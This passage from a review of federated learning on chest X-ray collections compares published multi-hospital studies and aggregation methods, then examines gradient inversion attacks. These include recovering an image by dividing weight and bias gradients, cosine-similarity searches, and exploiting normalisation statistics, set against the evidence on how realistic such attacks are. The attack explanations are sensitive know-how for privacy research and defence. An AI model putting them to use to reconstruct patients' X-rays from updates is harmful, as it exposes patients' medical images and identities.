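Simulations that divide one collection leave out many differences between real hospitals. Two recent studies instead used a whole chest X-ray collection to represent each hospital. The federations still ran on the researchers' own computers, but the patients, scanners and labelling methods differed between collections.

In *Boosting multi-demographic federated learning for chest radiograph analysis*, Lotfinia, Tayebiarasteh and colleagues (2025) used five collections of chest X-rays: CheXpert and the NIH's ChestX-ray14 from the United States, PadChest from Spain, and VinDr-CXR and a collection of children's X-rays from Vietnam. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches, to detect pneumonia and to identify X-rays with no finding. The server gave all five collections equal weight,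 although CheXpert had 128,356 training images and the children's collection had 7,728.

Poudel, Kunwor and colleagues (2026) used the four adult collections in *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts*. They started with BiomedCLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from 15 million captioned figures. It scores an X-ray for a finding by comparing the image with a sentence such as "Chest radiograph showing cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart). The clients trained only small added matrices, about 0.25% of the parameters, for five rounds, and the server again weighted the clients equally. The study tested five findings that all four collections label, including cardiomegaly and pleural effusion.

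The table pairs each collection's AUC from a model trained on that collection alone with its AUC from the federated model. The "two findings" come from Lotfinia and colleagues, and the "five findings" from Poudel and colleagues. The tasks differ, so only the change within each pair is meaningful.

| Test images | Two findings, alone | Two findings, federated | Five findings, alone | Five findings, federated |
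|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.810 | 0.793 | 0.636 | 0.732 |
| PadChest | 0.853 | 0.849 | 0.887 | 0.859 |
| NIH ChestX-ray14 | 0.692 | 0.715 | 0.771 | 0.771 |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.912 | 0.937 | 0.831 | 0.847 |
| Children (Vietnam) | 0.767 | 0.774 | | |

VinDr-CXR gained accuracy in both studies, although the second gain is small and comes from a single training run. PadChest lost accuracy in both, but both losses could be due to chance.

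In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, federated training significantly worsened performance on CheXpert. The entire loss came from pneumonia, where the AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.716, while the AUC for "no finding" stayed at 0.870. CheXpert has many uncertain pneumonia labels, which the researchers counted as negative. An X-ray with possible pneumonia could therefore be labeled negative in CheXpert and positive elsewhere, and this conflict may explain the loss.

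In Poudel's study, the federated model scored 0.096 higher on CheXpert than the model trained on CheXpert alone, but mostly because local training had failed. BiomedCLIP scored 0.652 on CheXpert without any training on the four collections, and training on CheXpert alone lowered this to 0.636. Even the model trained only on NIH images scored higher, at 0.694. Poudel and colleagues compare the federated model with the NIH model and report a gain of 0.038. They suspect that CheXpert's label quality and their own decision to count uncertain labels as positive caused the poor local result. On the other three collections, the federated model averaged 0.826 and the locally trained models averaged 0.830, so CheXpert accounts for all of the average gain over local training.

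Lotfinia and colleagues conclude that federation helps smaller adult collections and can harm larger ones, but their results only partly support this. The NIH collection and PadChest had almost the same number of training images (86,524 and 88,480), but accuracy improved only on the NIH collection. Accuracy on the children's collection, the smallest of all, didn't change significantly. Its AUC rose from 0.800 to 0.824 for pneumonia and fell slightly for "no finding". The effect of federation probably depends on how well a collection's patients and labels match the others, as well as on its size.

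Better starting parameters seem to help. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the federated training from DINOv2, a model that Meta trained on 142 million unlabelled images, mostly non-medical. The AUC rose to 0.786 for the children and 0.858 for PadChest, both significantly better than the local models. CheXpert recovered to 0.803, still slightly below its local model. But the local models had started from parameters trained on ImageNet, so it is impossible to tell how much of the advantage over local training comes from federation and how much from DINOv2.

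### How the server combines the models

Poudel and colleagues also tested having the server merge four separately trained models just once. Equal weights gave a mean AUC of 0.781, and weighting by dataset size gave 0.743. The CheXpert client's model was the worst of the four, but weighting by size gave it half of the influence because CheXpert has half of the training images.

Equal weights do not suit every federation. In Ziegler's simulation, they would give more than two thirds of the total weight to the 25 hospitals with ten images or fewer. The weight of a hospital with one X-ray would rise from 7 millionths to 1/36, and the shared model would depend far more on that one patient. Equal weighting works better when even the smallest client has thousands of images, as in the two international studies.

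Averaging can also fail for a purely mathematical reason. Poudel and colleagues used LoRA, which stores each change to the model as the product of two small matrices, B and A. Suppose, with single numbers instead of matrices, that one hospital has B = 1 and A = 1 and another has B = −1 and A = −1. Both have learned the same change, since the product is 1 in each case. But if the server averages the Bs and the As separately, both averages are 0 and the change disappears. Averaging the matrices separately gave a mean AUC of 0.684, about the same as the 0.687 of the untrained BiomedCLIP. Averaging the products and then compressing the result back into two small matrices gave 0.781.

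FedProx made no real difference. Over five rounds it reached a mean AUC of 0.799, compared with 0.802 for FedAvg. Poudel and colleagues think that LoRA already limits client drift because it allows only small changes to the model. Training on the pooled images gave 0.812, so federation came close, though the pooled model trained for three passes over the data instead of five.

### When a hospital is better off training alone

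The largest gains from federated learning appear where a hospital's own data aren't enough to learn the task. For example, *Federated Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection*, a test by the company Sherpa.ai of its own platform, reports an AUC of 0.966 for the federated model and 0.644 for single-hospital models. The simulated hospitals had different mixes of diagnoses, and a model trained on hardly any normal X-rays can't learn to tell them from pneumonia, so the local models were a weak baseline.

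PadChest's results suggest that a hospital with tens of thousands of well-labelled X-rays has less to gain from the shared model and may even lose accuracy on its own patients. It can test the shared model and its own model on the same held-out patients and keep whichever does better. A hospital with three test images can't do this, so it has to judge from other hospitals' results whether the shared model is worth the privacy risk to its patients.

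## Rebuilding X-rays from model updates, and why small hospitals are most exposed

If a hospital trained on a single X-ray, whoever runs the server can calculate the exact input to some layers of the network from the hospital's update. Recovering the X-ray from that input usually requires a search, and each extra image in the update makes the search harder.

### One image in a linear layer

A linear layer, also called a fully connected layer, adds up weighted inputs, like the simple classifier whose gradient for one image was (p − y)·x. It usually also adds a constant, the bias, and the server then gets two gradients:

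- for the weights: (p − y) · x
- for the bias: p − y

Dividing the first by the second leaves x, which is the image.

Suppose an X-ray has only four pixels, with values (0.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4). It shows no finding, so y = 0, and the model gives p = 0.3. The weight gradient is (0.06, 0.24, 0.18, 0.12) and the bias gradient is 0.3. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives (0.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4), which is the original X-ray. The attacker doesn't need to know p or y, and the learning rate cancels out because it multiplies both gradients.

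The bias gradient also reveals the label. Since p lies between 0 and 1, p − y is positive when y = 0 and negative when y = 1. The networks that Ziegler and colleagues trained end in such a layer, so an update from a hospital with one X-ray reveals whether that X-ray is normal, even if nobody rebuilds the image.

In *Inverting Gradients*, Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) proved that the division works for any fully connected layer, anywhere in the network, unless the gradient there is zero. In DenseNet121 and ResNet50, only the last layer is fully connected, so the division returns the features that the earlier layers computed from the X-ray, not the X-ray itself. Those features still contain some information about the image.

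### How two images blend

Now add a second normal X-ray, B, for which the model gives p = 0.1. The server receives the average of the two gradients:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray A (p = 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| X-ray B (p = 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Average weight gradient | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.105 | 0.085 |
| Divided by the average bias gradient, 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.525 | 0.425 |

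The last row is three quarters of A plus one quarter of B. These weights are proportional to the model's errors, 0.3 and 0.1, so the image with the larger error dominates the blend. If p had been 0.003 for B, the result would have been 99% A. A patient's X-ray can therefore stand out even in a larger batch if the model's error on it is large. If one X-ray has a finding and the other doesn't, the errors have opposite signs, and the division can produce pixel values that no real image has.

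A layer with many outputs gives the attacker many blends of the same images in different proportions, which makes the images easier to separate. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, used this in an attack and got substantially better reconstructions in some settings. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact batch size, because a moderate overestimate generally did not worsen the results.

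### Searching for an image that fits

For networks that don't start with a linear layer, the attacker uses gradient inversion:

1. Start with an image of random noise.
2. Run it through the model that the server sent out, and compute the gradient it would produce.
3. Compare this gradient with the one from the hospital.
4. Change the image slightly so that the two gradients become more alike, and repeat from step 2.

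Write g for the hospital's gradient and g(x′) for the gradient of the trial image x′. In the version that Geiping and colleagues proposed and Ziegler and colleagues used, the search minimises

1 − ⟨g(x′), g⟩ / (‖g(x′)‖ · ‖g‖) + β · TV(x′)

The fraction is the cosine similarity. The numerator multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1, although the second is twice as long. TV is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. It steers the search away from speckled images, and β sets its weight.

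Ziegler and colleagues misprint the denominator as ‖g(x′) − g‖, the length of the difference between the gradients. This length shrinks to zero as the gradients become equal, so the fraction would grow without limit. Their program builds on Geiping and colleagues' published code, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

Earlier attacks minimised the plain distance between the gradients. Geiping and colleagues argue that a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the model already handles an image, while its direction carries information about the image's content. When they used plain distance in their own attack, the quality of their reconstructions from a trained network fell from 20.1 to 15.1 decibels. Leaving out the smoothness term lowered quality by only 0.2 decibels.

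Different images can produce similar gradients, so a close gradient match doesn't prove that the attacker has found the patient's X-ray. Researchers also disagree about whether the attack is realistic. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, consider it unlikely against modern, well-optimised systems, even with one image per batch.

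### Measuring the result in decibels

Researchers often score a reconstruction by its peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(MAX / √MSE)

MAX is the range of possible pixel values, and MSE is the average squared difference between the pixels of the two images. If pixels range from 0 to 1, a typical error of 0.1 gives 20 decibels and one of 0.2 gives 14. Halving the error adds about 6 decibels.

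Low scores are hard to interpret, because even a plain grey rectangle scores above zero decibels. If the rectangle has the average brightness of the X-ray, its typical error equals the standard deviation of the X-ray's pixels. *In-depth Analysis of Privacy Threats in Federated Learning for Medical Data* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2024) gives a standard deviation of about 0.27 for a set of COVID-19 chest X-rays, so the grey rectangle would score about 11.4 decibels. A reconstruction with visible ribs in slightly the wrong place could score lower than that. Geiping and colleagues saw the same problem with photographs, where reconstructions from a trained network looked better than those from an untrained one but scored 14 decibels instead of 20. Judging a reconstruction therefore requires looking at the image as well as its score.

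### Image count, batch size and local steps

Ziegler and colleagues resized their X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels, so each one adds 50,176 unknown values to the search. DenseNet121 has about 7 million parameters, and the update contains one number for each. About 140 images have as many pixels as the update has numbers. The smallest of the five large hospitals has 26,344 training images, or 1.3 billion pixels, and nobody could recover all of them exactly from 7 million numbers alone.

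An attacker may still recover a few images from an averaged gradient. Geiping and colleagues averaged the gradients of 100 small photographs and tried to rebuild them all. Most of the results were unrecognisable, but the best five showed what was in the photograph. Some images were degraded more than others, as in the two-pixel-row blend above, where one image outweighed the other.

The batch size and the number of local steps determine how the images combine in the update. If the hospital takes one step on one batch, the update is a simple average over the images, and the attacker knows the parameters at which the hospital computed it. If the hospital takes several steps, every step after the first starts from parameters that only the hospital has seen, so the attacker has to simulate them. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *SoK* that reconstruction becomes harder as the number of local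 steps grows.

But what the hospital does in those steps also matters, as an experiment by Geiping and colleagues on an untrained network and small photographs suggests:

| Images | Batch size | Passes | Steps | Mean PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 25.1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 16.9 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 16.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 16.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 14.7 |

Five training steps on the same eight images protected them no better than one step. Four steps, each on a different pair of images, made the attack harder. With a single image, even 100 steps didn't reduce reconstruction quality.

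A hospital with one X-ray is therefore in the worst position on all three counts. Its batch size is one whatever the federation's settings, it takes one step per pass, and any extra passes would reuse the same X-ray. A hospital with 26,344 images takes 2,635 steps per pass with batches of ten, and it could choose larger batches.

Stronger attacks may weaken the protection that larger hospitals have. *NL-SME* (2025) describes an attack designed for updates from several local steps. *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) adds a generative model that steers the search towards realistic images. Larger batches reduced the accuracy of every attack in that study, but reduced the new attack's the least.

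Average results can also hide rounds that leak more than usual. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning in Radiology Reports* (2026) reconstructed text rather than images, and found that some rounds with batches of 256 leaked as much as rounds with batches of 64. A hospital that takes part in 20 rounds gives an attacker 20 chances, and one good reconstruction is enough to expose patient data.

### Attacks on hospitals with one to ten X-rays

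Ziegler and colleagues attacked simulated hospitals with up to ten training images, all of which fit in a single batch. They ran each attack three times from different random noise, with 20,000 search steps per run. The table shows the mean PSNR and standard deviation after the fourth round of training, with frozen normalisation layers, which made the attack easier:

| Images in the batch | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
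|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.42 ± 5.25 | 11.70 ± 2.23 |
| 2 | 11.79 ± 1.20 | 12.47 ± 3.24 |
| 4 | 14.60 ± 2.86 | 12.67 ± 2.24 |
| 10 | 9.01 ± 3.13 | 8.15 ± 2.82 |

For both networks, the rebuilt X-rays were worst with ten images per batch, but quality did not fall steadily between one and four. ResNet50's updates gave better reconstructions with four images than with two, and DenseNet121's scores hardly changed. Each batch size involved different patients, and some X-rays may be easier to rebuild than others, so these differences could have little to do with batch size.

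The mean also understates the risk to some patients. Ziegler and colleagues found at least one recognisable reconstruction in every batch, including the batches of ten, where the mean is below the score of a grey rectangle. Being one of ten patients in an update protects most of them, but a patient can't know in advance whether their X-ray will be recognisable.

These results provide little evidence about medium-sized hospitals. An attack on one of the hospitals with 350 images would have had to handle 35 steps on different images, and Ziegler and colleagues report no such attack. They say the method's main limitation is that it is restricted to small datasets.

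### Nine hospitals and one "high-risk client"

*Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues, 2022) tested a wider range of sizes. It simulated nine hospitals training a ResNet-18 to tell normal chest X-rays from those of COVID-19 patients. Four hospitals had 8, 32, 128 and 512 training images and used batches of four. Another four had the same numbers of images but used batches of eight. The ninth, the "high-risk client", had only one image, a normal X-ray. Every hospital made one pass over its data per round, for 100 rounds.

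Hatamizadeh and colleagues start their attack from an average of many X-rays from a different collection instead of random noise. This helps the search, but it complicates the scoring because the average already looks like a chest. They therefore measured whether the reconstruction was more similar to the patient's X-ray than the average was, using a similarity score called SSIM, which is 1 for identical images. The average scored 0.37 against the high-risk client's X-ray, so a reconstruction had to score above 0.37 to count as a leak.

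Only the high-risk client leaked data by this measure. In a second test, the researchers compared each reconstruction with all 2,960 training and validation images in the federation and picked the closest. For the high-risk client, this identified the correct X-ray. For the other hospitals, reconstructions from late rounds looked like real chest X-rays but didn't match any patient in the training data. An attacker without the originals would therefore struggle to tell whether a convincing reconstruction matched a real patient's X-ray.

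One of the hospitals that didn't leak had eight images in a single batch, close to the ten-image batches for which Ziegler and colleagues reconstructed recognisable X-rays. The normalisation layers were active in one study and frozen in the other, which probably explains much of the difference in results. Ziegler and colleagues also judged the best image in each batch by eye, while Hatamizadeh and colleagues used averages and confidence intervals.

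To isolate the effect of size, Hatamizadeh and colleagues also kept one X-ray in a hospital's training set and gradually added other images. The reconstruction of that X-ray got worse whether the extra images made the batch larger or added local steps. Because the target stayed the same, this is better evidence for the effect of size than a comparison between different patients.

The experiment's one flaw is that the high-risk client's X-ray was also in another hospital's training set, so the shared model learned from it twice. The effect is probably small, because that hospital had only 8 of the federation's 1,360 distinct training images.

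### Do early or late updates leak more?

Ziegler and colleagues attacked the same child's X-ray after the first and the fourth round:

| | After round 1 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 12.29 ± 0.71 | 18.42 ± 5.25 |
| DenseNet121 | 10.98 ± 0.18 | 11.70 ± 2.23 |

For ResNet50, the typical pixel error fell from about 24% to 12% of the brightness range. DenseNet121's gain of 0.7 decibels is smaller than the variation between its three runs. The evidence is thin, with only one X-ray and three runs per network. But more variation between runs helps an attacker, who can repeat the search many times and keep the result whose gradient fits best.

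Most earlier and later work suggests the opposite. In *A Quantitative Metric for Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated how much information gradients contain about the training data, and found that they contain the most during the first pass through the data. They reason that every record is new to the model at that point, so the gradient strongly reflects the model's errors. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) also reports much weaker reconstructions from later rounds, and Du and colleagues conclude that the attacks work only early in training.

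One common explanation is that gradients shrink as the model improves. Ziegler and colleagues did find larger gradients in the first round, but the attack was less successful then. This isn't surprising, because the attack uses cosine similarity, which ignores the gradient's length.

"Early" also means different things in these studies. Liu and colleagues used a one-layer model that predicts income from census records, which has no image features to learn. In the hospital simulation, the networks started with parameters learned from everyday photographs before adapting to X-rays. Hatamizadeh and colleagues started the same way and also reconstructed better images from later rounds. They suggest this was because the model had by then learned more useful features of X-rays.

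Das and colleagues compared a randomly initialised ResNet-18 with one trained on everyday photographs. After shrinking the images to 32 × 32 pixels, they rebuilt 75% of COVID-19 X-rays from the random network and 30% from the trained one. This doesn't necessarily contradict the other two studies, because neither network had trained on X-rays. But Hatamizadeh and colleagues also tested random starting parameters and found that they made recognisable reconstructions less likely. Their attack used a starting image and extra information from the normalisation layers, so the two results are hard to compare and the disagreement is unresolved.

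Whether early or late updates reveal more may not matter much for a small hospital. It can't protect itself by joining only early or only late, since it could choose the riskier period. If it takes part throughout, whoever runs the server can store all its updates and attack each of them.

### What a rebuilt X-ray gives away

A blurred reconstruction may still show a patient's sex or age. To test this, Ziegler and colleagues trained two models on CheXpert, one to predict sex and one to predict age. They applied them to 35 X-rays from 15 small adult hospitals and to the reconstructions of those X-rays:

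| Images | Sex (AUC) | Age (mean error in years) |
|---|---|---|
| Original X-rays | 0.71 | 11.5 |
| Rebuilt from ResNet50 | 0.69 | 15.4 |
| Rebuilt from DenseNet121 | 0.56 | 15.2 |

The model predicted sex almost as well from ResNet50's reconstructions as from the originals, but little better than chance from DenseNet121's. With 35 images, though, an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.09, so even the gap between the two networks could be chance. The error in predicted age was 15 years on the successful reconstructions, compared with about 19 years on reconstructions that had failed because the hospitals added noise to their updates. This suggests that the successful reconstructions contained some information about age, though not much.

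The models did unexpectedly poorly on the original X-rays. On other CheXpert images, they had reached an AUC of 0.97 for sex and an error of 6 years for age. Ziegler and colleagues attribute the drop to the small sample, but that alone is unlikely to explain a fall in AUC for sex from 0.97 to 0.71. If something else was wrong with the test, it may also have hidden some of what the reconstructions reveal.

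A sharper reconstruction could identify the patient. In *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021) trained a network to decide whether two chest X-rays show the same person. It reached an AUC of 0.994 on the NIH's ChestX-ray14 and 0.987 on CheXpert, without training on CheXpert. The network relied mainly on the shape of the lungs and ribs. It still recognised 86% of matching pairs when the two X-rays were twelve years apart, and new diseases made almost no difference.

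The researchers also used a network to search a collection for other X-rays of the same patient. On CheXpert, the top result came from the right patient for 94% of X-rays. On ChestX-ray14, the figure was 98% even at 224 × 224 pixels, the size used in the hospital simulation. Macpherson and others later got a similar result with over a million X-rays, according to *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* (2026).

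To identify the patient in a rebuilt X-ray, an attacker needs a named X-ray of the same person, perhaps from a stolen disc or a data breach. Even without a name, a match in a public collection could reveal a diagnosis or other details. The update would also reveal where the patient was treated, because the server can link each update to the hospital that sent it.

These recognition rates are for clean X-rays. They would presumably be lower for a reconstruction at 12 decibels, which has lost much of the detail. Hatamizadeh and colleagues' matching test shows that a good reconstruction can be matched to the original image, but finding a different X-ray of the same patient is harder. Removing a patient's identity from an X-ray while keeping its medical content is still a research problem. Paul, Shovo and Sidibé (2026) try to solve it in *LAPIS* by replacing the identifying part of the image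 with another patient's.

### Averaging more often

Averaging after a fixed number of batches would reduce client drift, but Ziegler and colleagues warn that it would also make reconstruction easier.

The large hospital has 26,344 images and trains in batches of ten. With one average per pass, it sends a single update that combines 2,635 steps. If it sent an update after every batch, the server would receive 2,635 updates per pass, each from ten images or fewer. Ziegler and colleagues found at least one recognisable X-ray in each batch of ten that they attacked. If that held for every batch, an attacker could rebuild more than 2,600 of the hospital's X-rays in one pass, and its patients would lose most of the protection that its size gives them.

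A compromise is to average after every ten batches, so that each update blends 100 images. But in the earlier two-hospital example, ten steps between averages still left the shared model at 6.0 instead of the ideal 8.0.

Larger batches are a better option for large hospitals. If a hospital takes one step on 1,000 images and then sends its update, the update blends all 1,000 images and there is no drift within the round. Training is slower, however, because the model changes only once for every 1,000 images instead of 100 times.

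A hospital with one X-ray can't do this. If the server averages after every batch, the hospital can train on the same X-ray in each of the 2,635 rounds that the large hospital needs for one pass, which gives the attacker 2,635 updates from one patient. Alternatively, it can skip most of the rounds, but then it contributes almost nothing to the model.

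## Normalisation layers, model design and the dispute over realistic risk

Ziegler and colleagues rebuilt recognisable X-rays only from networks with frozen batch normalisation layers. When the same hospital trained every layer on the same X-ray, the attack recovered nothing useful. Most networks train with active normalisation layers, so some researchers conclude that gradient inversion is mainly a danger in the laboratory, but others have found ways to attack networks with active layers.

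### Active and frozen normalisation

Inside a network, an image becomes a set of channels, each of which is a grid of numbers. A batch normalisation layer rescales every channel so that its values stay in a similar range during training. It turns each value x into

y = a · (x − μ) / √(σ² + c) + b

Here μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, a and b are learned parameters, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

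In training mode, the layer calculates μ and σ² from the current batch. If the batch is a single X-ray, it calculates them from all the positions in the channel. The layer also keeps running averages of both, which the finished model uses to diagnose one patient at a time. A frozen layer uses these stored averages during training too, and its a and b don't change.

Suppose a channel contains the values 2, 4, 6 and 8, with a = 1 and b = 0. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so training mode gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Doubling the values to 4, 8, 12 and 16 would give the same outputs. A frozen layer with a stored mean of 5 and standard deviation of 2 would give −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for the original values, but −0.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5 for the doubled ones.

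What the server can learn depends on whether the normalisation layers are in training mode or frozen. In ResNet50 and DenseNet121, a normalisation layer comes right after the first set of image filters. In training mode, doubling every input value therefore leaves the whole gradient practically unchanged, so nobody can work out the image's contrast from the gradient alone. When the layers are frozen, the gradient depends on the contrast.

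Frozen layers also simplify the search for the image because they multiply each value in a channel by one known number and add another. In training mode, changing one pixel of the trial image changes μ and σ², which in turn change every value in the channel. Valadi and colleagues think this is why some networks resist the attack in training mode but not when their normalisation layers are frozen.

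### What happened when different layers were trainable

Ziegler and colleagues compared three ways of training by attacking one child's X-ray after the first round. The table shows the mean PSNR over three runs, together with the AUC of the shared model:

| Layers trained | ResNet50: PSNR | ResNet50: AUC | DenseNet121: PSNR | DenseNet121: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.73 ± 0.09 | 0.916 | 8.16 ± 0.03 | 0.947 |
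| All except normalisation | 12.29 ± 0.71 | 0.938 | 10.98 ± 0.18 | 0.935 |
| Only the last | 8.50 ± 0.12 | 0.813 | 8.07 ± 0.03 | 0.714 |

For ResNet50, freezing the normalisation layers reduced the typical pixel error in the rebuilt images from 33% to 24% of the brightness range. DenseNet121 scored 10.98 decibels, but a plain grey rectangle might score about the same, so this figure alone wouldn't prove that the attack worked. The rebuilt images showed recognisable features, but they all came from a single X-ray.

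Training only the last layer also stopped the attack. The update then depends on the X-ray only through the features that reach that layer. There are 2,048 of these in ResNet50 and 1,024 in DenseNet121, compared with 50,176 pixels in the X-ray. But the AUC fell so far that few hospitals would accept the model.

Active normalisation layers mix information from all the images in a batch, which makes it hard to track how much privacy each patient loses. Hospitals that seek formal privacy protection by training with DP-SGD, which adds noise to the gradients, therefore often freeze these layers. If they later drop the noise because it lowers accuracy too much, but leave the layers frozen, they end up with the only one of the three setups in which the attack worked. They might see no reason to unfreeze them, since ResNet50 was slightly more accurate with frozen layers. A federation that decides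 against noise should reconsider freezing at the same time.

Unfreezing the layers isn't a reliable defence, however. The attack Ziegler and colleagues used doesn't rely on the normalisation statistics, and they warn that small modifications might make it work in setups that look safe.

### Attacking active layers through their statistics

Hatamizadeh and colleagues made such a modification. In their federation, the hospitals trained with active normalisation and sent the server their running averages along with the other parameters. After each batch, a layer updates its stored mean like this:

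new stored mean = 0.9 · old stored mean + 0.1 · batch mean

The variance follows the same rule. The attack looks for an image that matches the hospital's gradient and produces similar means and variances in every normalisation layer. These means and variances supply information that the gradient lacks, including the contrast.

The researchers tested how each part of the attack affected the result, using the hospital with one X-ray after ten rounds. The attack failed without the normalisation statistics, or when it used the wrong version of the shared model. With the statistics and the correct model, it recovered parts of the X-ray, but the anatomy didn't fit together. Starting from an average chest X-ray instead of random noise fixed this and gave the best result, while starting from an average retinal photograph made the anatomy worse.

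The average X-ray therefore helped, though it is hard to say how much. Any similarity score above the average X-ray's own 0.37 counted as a leak, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues note that even a score of about 0.5 can mean nothing is recognisable.

Valadi and colleagues later found a way to get more out of the same statistics. The server knows the old stored mean, because it sent it, so it can solve the update rule for the batch mean:

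batch mean = 10 · new stored mean − 9 · old stored mean

If the server sent a stored mean of 5.0 and the hospital returned 5.3, the batch mean was 10 × 5.3 − 9 × 5.0 = 8. This calculation is exact only if the hospital took a single training step. In Ziegler's simulation, a hospital with one X-ray takes one step in every round, so if its normalisation layers were active, it would reveal the X-ray's exact mean in every channel. At a hospital that takes 2,635 steps, the stored values blend many batches, and this calculation can't separate them.

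A hospital could keep its normalisation statistics private, as in FedBN, but this may not be enough to protect its images. On one version of ResNet-18, Valadi and colleagues estimated the statistics from other images and still got better reconstructions than the earlier method did with the hospital's own running averages.

### The case that the risk is overstated

Valadi and colleagues improved the attack but concluded that it is unlikely to work against modern image networks, even though they gave the attacker nearly every advantage. In most tests, the update came from one image and one training step, and the attacker knew the label.

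A failed attack can mean that the gradient doesn't contain the necessary information or that the search got stuck. To tell these apart, the researchers developed a test that starts from random noise x₀ and moves in a straight line to the true image x*:

x(s) = (1 − s) · x₀ + s · x*

At s = 0 the image is pure noise, and at s = 1 it is the original. At regular points on the line, the test measures how much a small step towards the original improves the gradient match, then tries ten random steps of the same length. The score ν is the share of cases in which at least one random step does better. If ν is near 0, improving the gradient match generally leads towards the patient's image. If the step towards the original were no better than a random one, at least one of the ten would beat it 10 times out of 11, so ν would be about 0.91.

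DETR, a network that locates objects in photographs, has exactly that score. YOLOv8-nano, another object detector, scored 0.97 with active normalisation and 0.00 with frozen layers, and the full attack recovered a faint image only with frozen layers. A low score doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed. ViT-B/16 scored 0.09 and ConvNeXt-T scored 0.01 on small photographs, but the attack failed on both.

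The test takes less computation than a full attack. It requires the original image, so a hospital could run it on its own data before joining a federation. But it doesn't yet work for images of 224 × 224 pixels, the size Ziegler and colleagues used. At that size every network scored 0, including those that resisted the attack.

The results of the full attacks were as follows:

| Network | Setup | Recognisable reconstruction? |
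|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | Photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, one image | Partly |
| Swin-T | The same, two images | No |
| SwinV2-T, ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T, ConvNeXt-T | Photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, one image | No |
| Swin-T, SwinV2-T | Adapted to 32 × 32 pixels | Yes |
| ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T, ConvNeXt-T | Adapted to 32 × 32 pixels | No |
| ResNet-18, normalising before each convolution | Active normalisation | Yes |
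| ResNet-18, normalising after each convolution | Active normalisation | No |
| ResNet-18, normalising after each convolution | Frozen normalisation | Yes |
| YOLOv8-nano | Active normalisation | No |
| YOLOv8-nano | Frozen normalisation | Faintly |
| RetinaNet, DETR | Either | No |

The ResNet-18 results agree with Ziegler's. ResNet50 also normalises after each convolution (a layer of image filters), and it too leaked only when its normalisation layers were frozen. DenseNet121 mostly normalises before the convolutions, like the version of ResNet-18 that leaked with active layers. Ziegler's attack failed on DenseNet121 with active layers, but it didn't use the normalisation statistics, so an attack that uses them might succeed.

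The result from Hatamizadeh and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the table, because they rebuilt an X-ray from a ResNet-18 with active normalisation layers. But they attacked one X-ray and started from an average chest image, whereas Valadi and colleagues ran their ResNet-18 tests on batches of 16 small photographs.

Other researchers have reported similar results for ordinary gradient inversion. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, tested it on photographs of objects and faces. Reconstructions got worse with larger batches, higher resolution and more complicated networks. One image was harder to recover from a ResNet-50 than 64 images from a ResNet-18. The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict leakage, though, since Ziegler's ResNet50 leaked more than DenseNet121 despite having over three times as many. *Aegis* (2026), which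 proposes a defence for medical federations, also reports that the attack's success drops sharply with realistic batches and datasets.

Valadi's evidence is narrower than the number of networks suggests. Each setup involved a single target, and the researchers picked the 224 × 224 photograph from five candidates because Swin-T leaked it most clearly. Another photograph might have been easier to recover from the other networks. The researchers also judged the reconstructions partly by eye, because the similarity scores were of little help. One recognisable ResNet-18 reconstruction scored 0.040 and an unrecognisable one scored 0.041. Five of the seven researchers list an affiliation with Scaleout Systems, a company that makes federated learning software. This is a reason to want an independent repetition, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

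Valadi and colleagues say their conclusions don't cover common medical-imaging setups. These often resemble the setups that leaked because they use small networks, low resolution or normalisation before the convolutions.

### Attackers who know what X-rays look like

Valadi and colleagues also excluded learned image priors, which restrict an attack's search to realistic images. An ordinary attack adjusts every pixel separately and can end up with an image that no camera or X-ray machine would produce.

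A common method uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into an image G(z). As *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) explains, the attacker trains the generator on public images and then searches for the z whose image produces the gradient closest to the hospital's. For an X-ray in Ziegler's study, the attacker could search over perhaps a few hundred numbers instead of 50,176 pixels.

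Guo and colleagues consider such attacks a minimal threat because they depend on many other conditions. The generator's training images must resemble the private ones, and Bouros and Liavas point out that an attacker may not have suitable images. This objection is good in general but weak for adult chest X-rays, because CheXpert alone contains more than 200,000 and there are several other large public collections. Children's X-rays are scarcer, with 5,856 images in the Mendeley collection.

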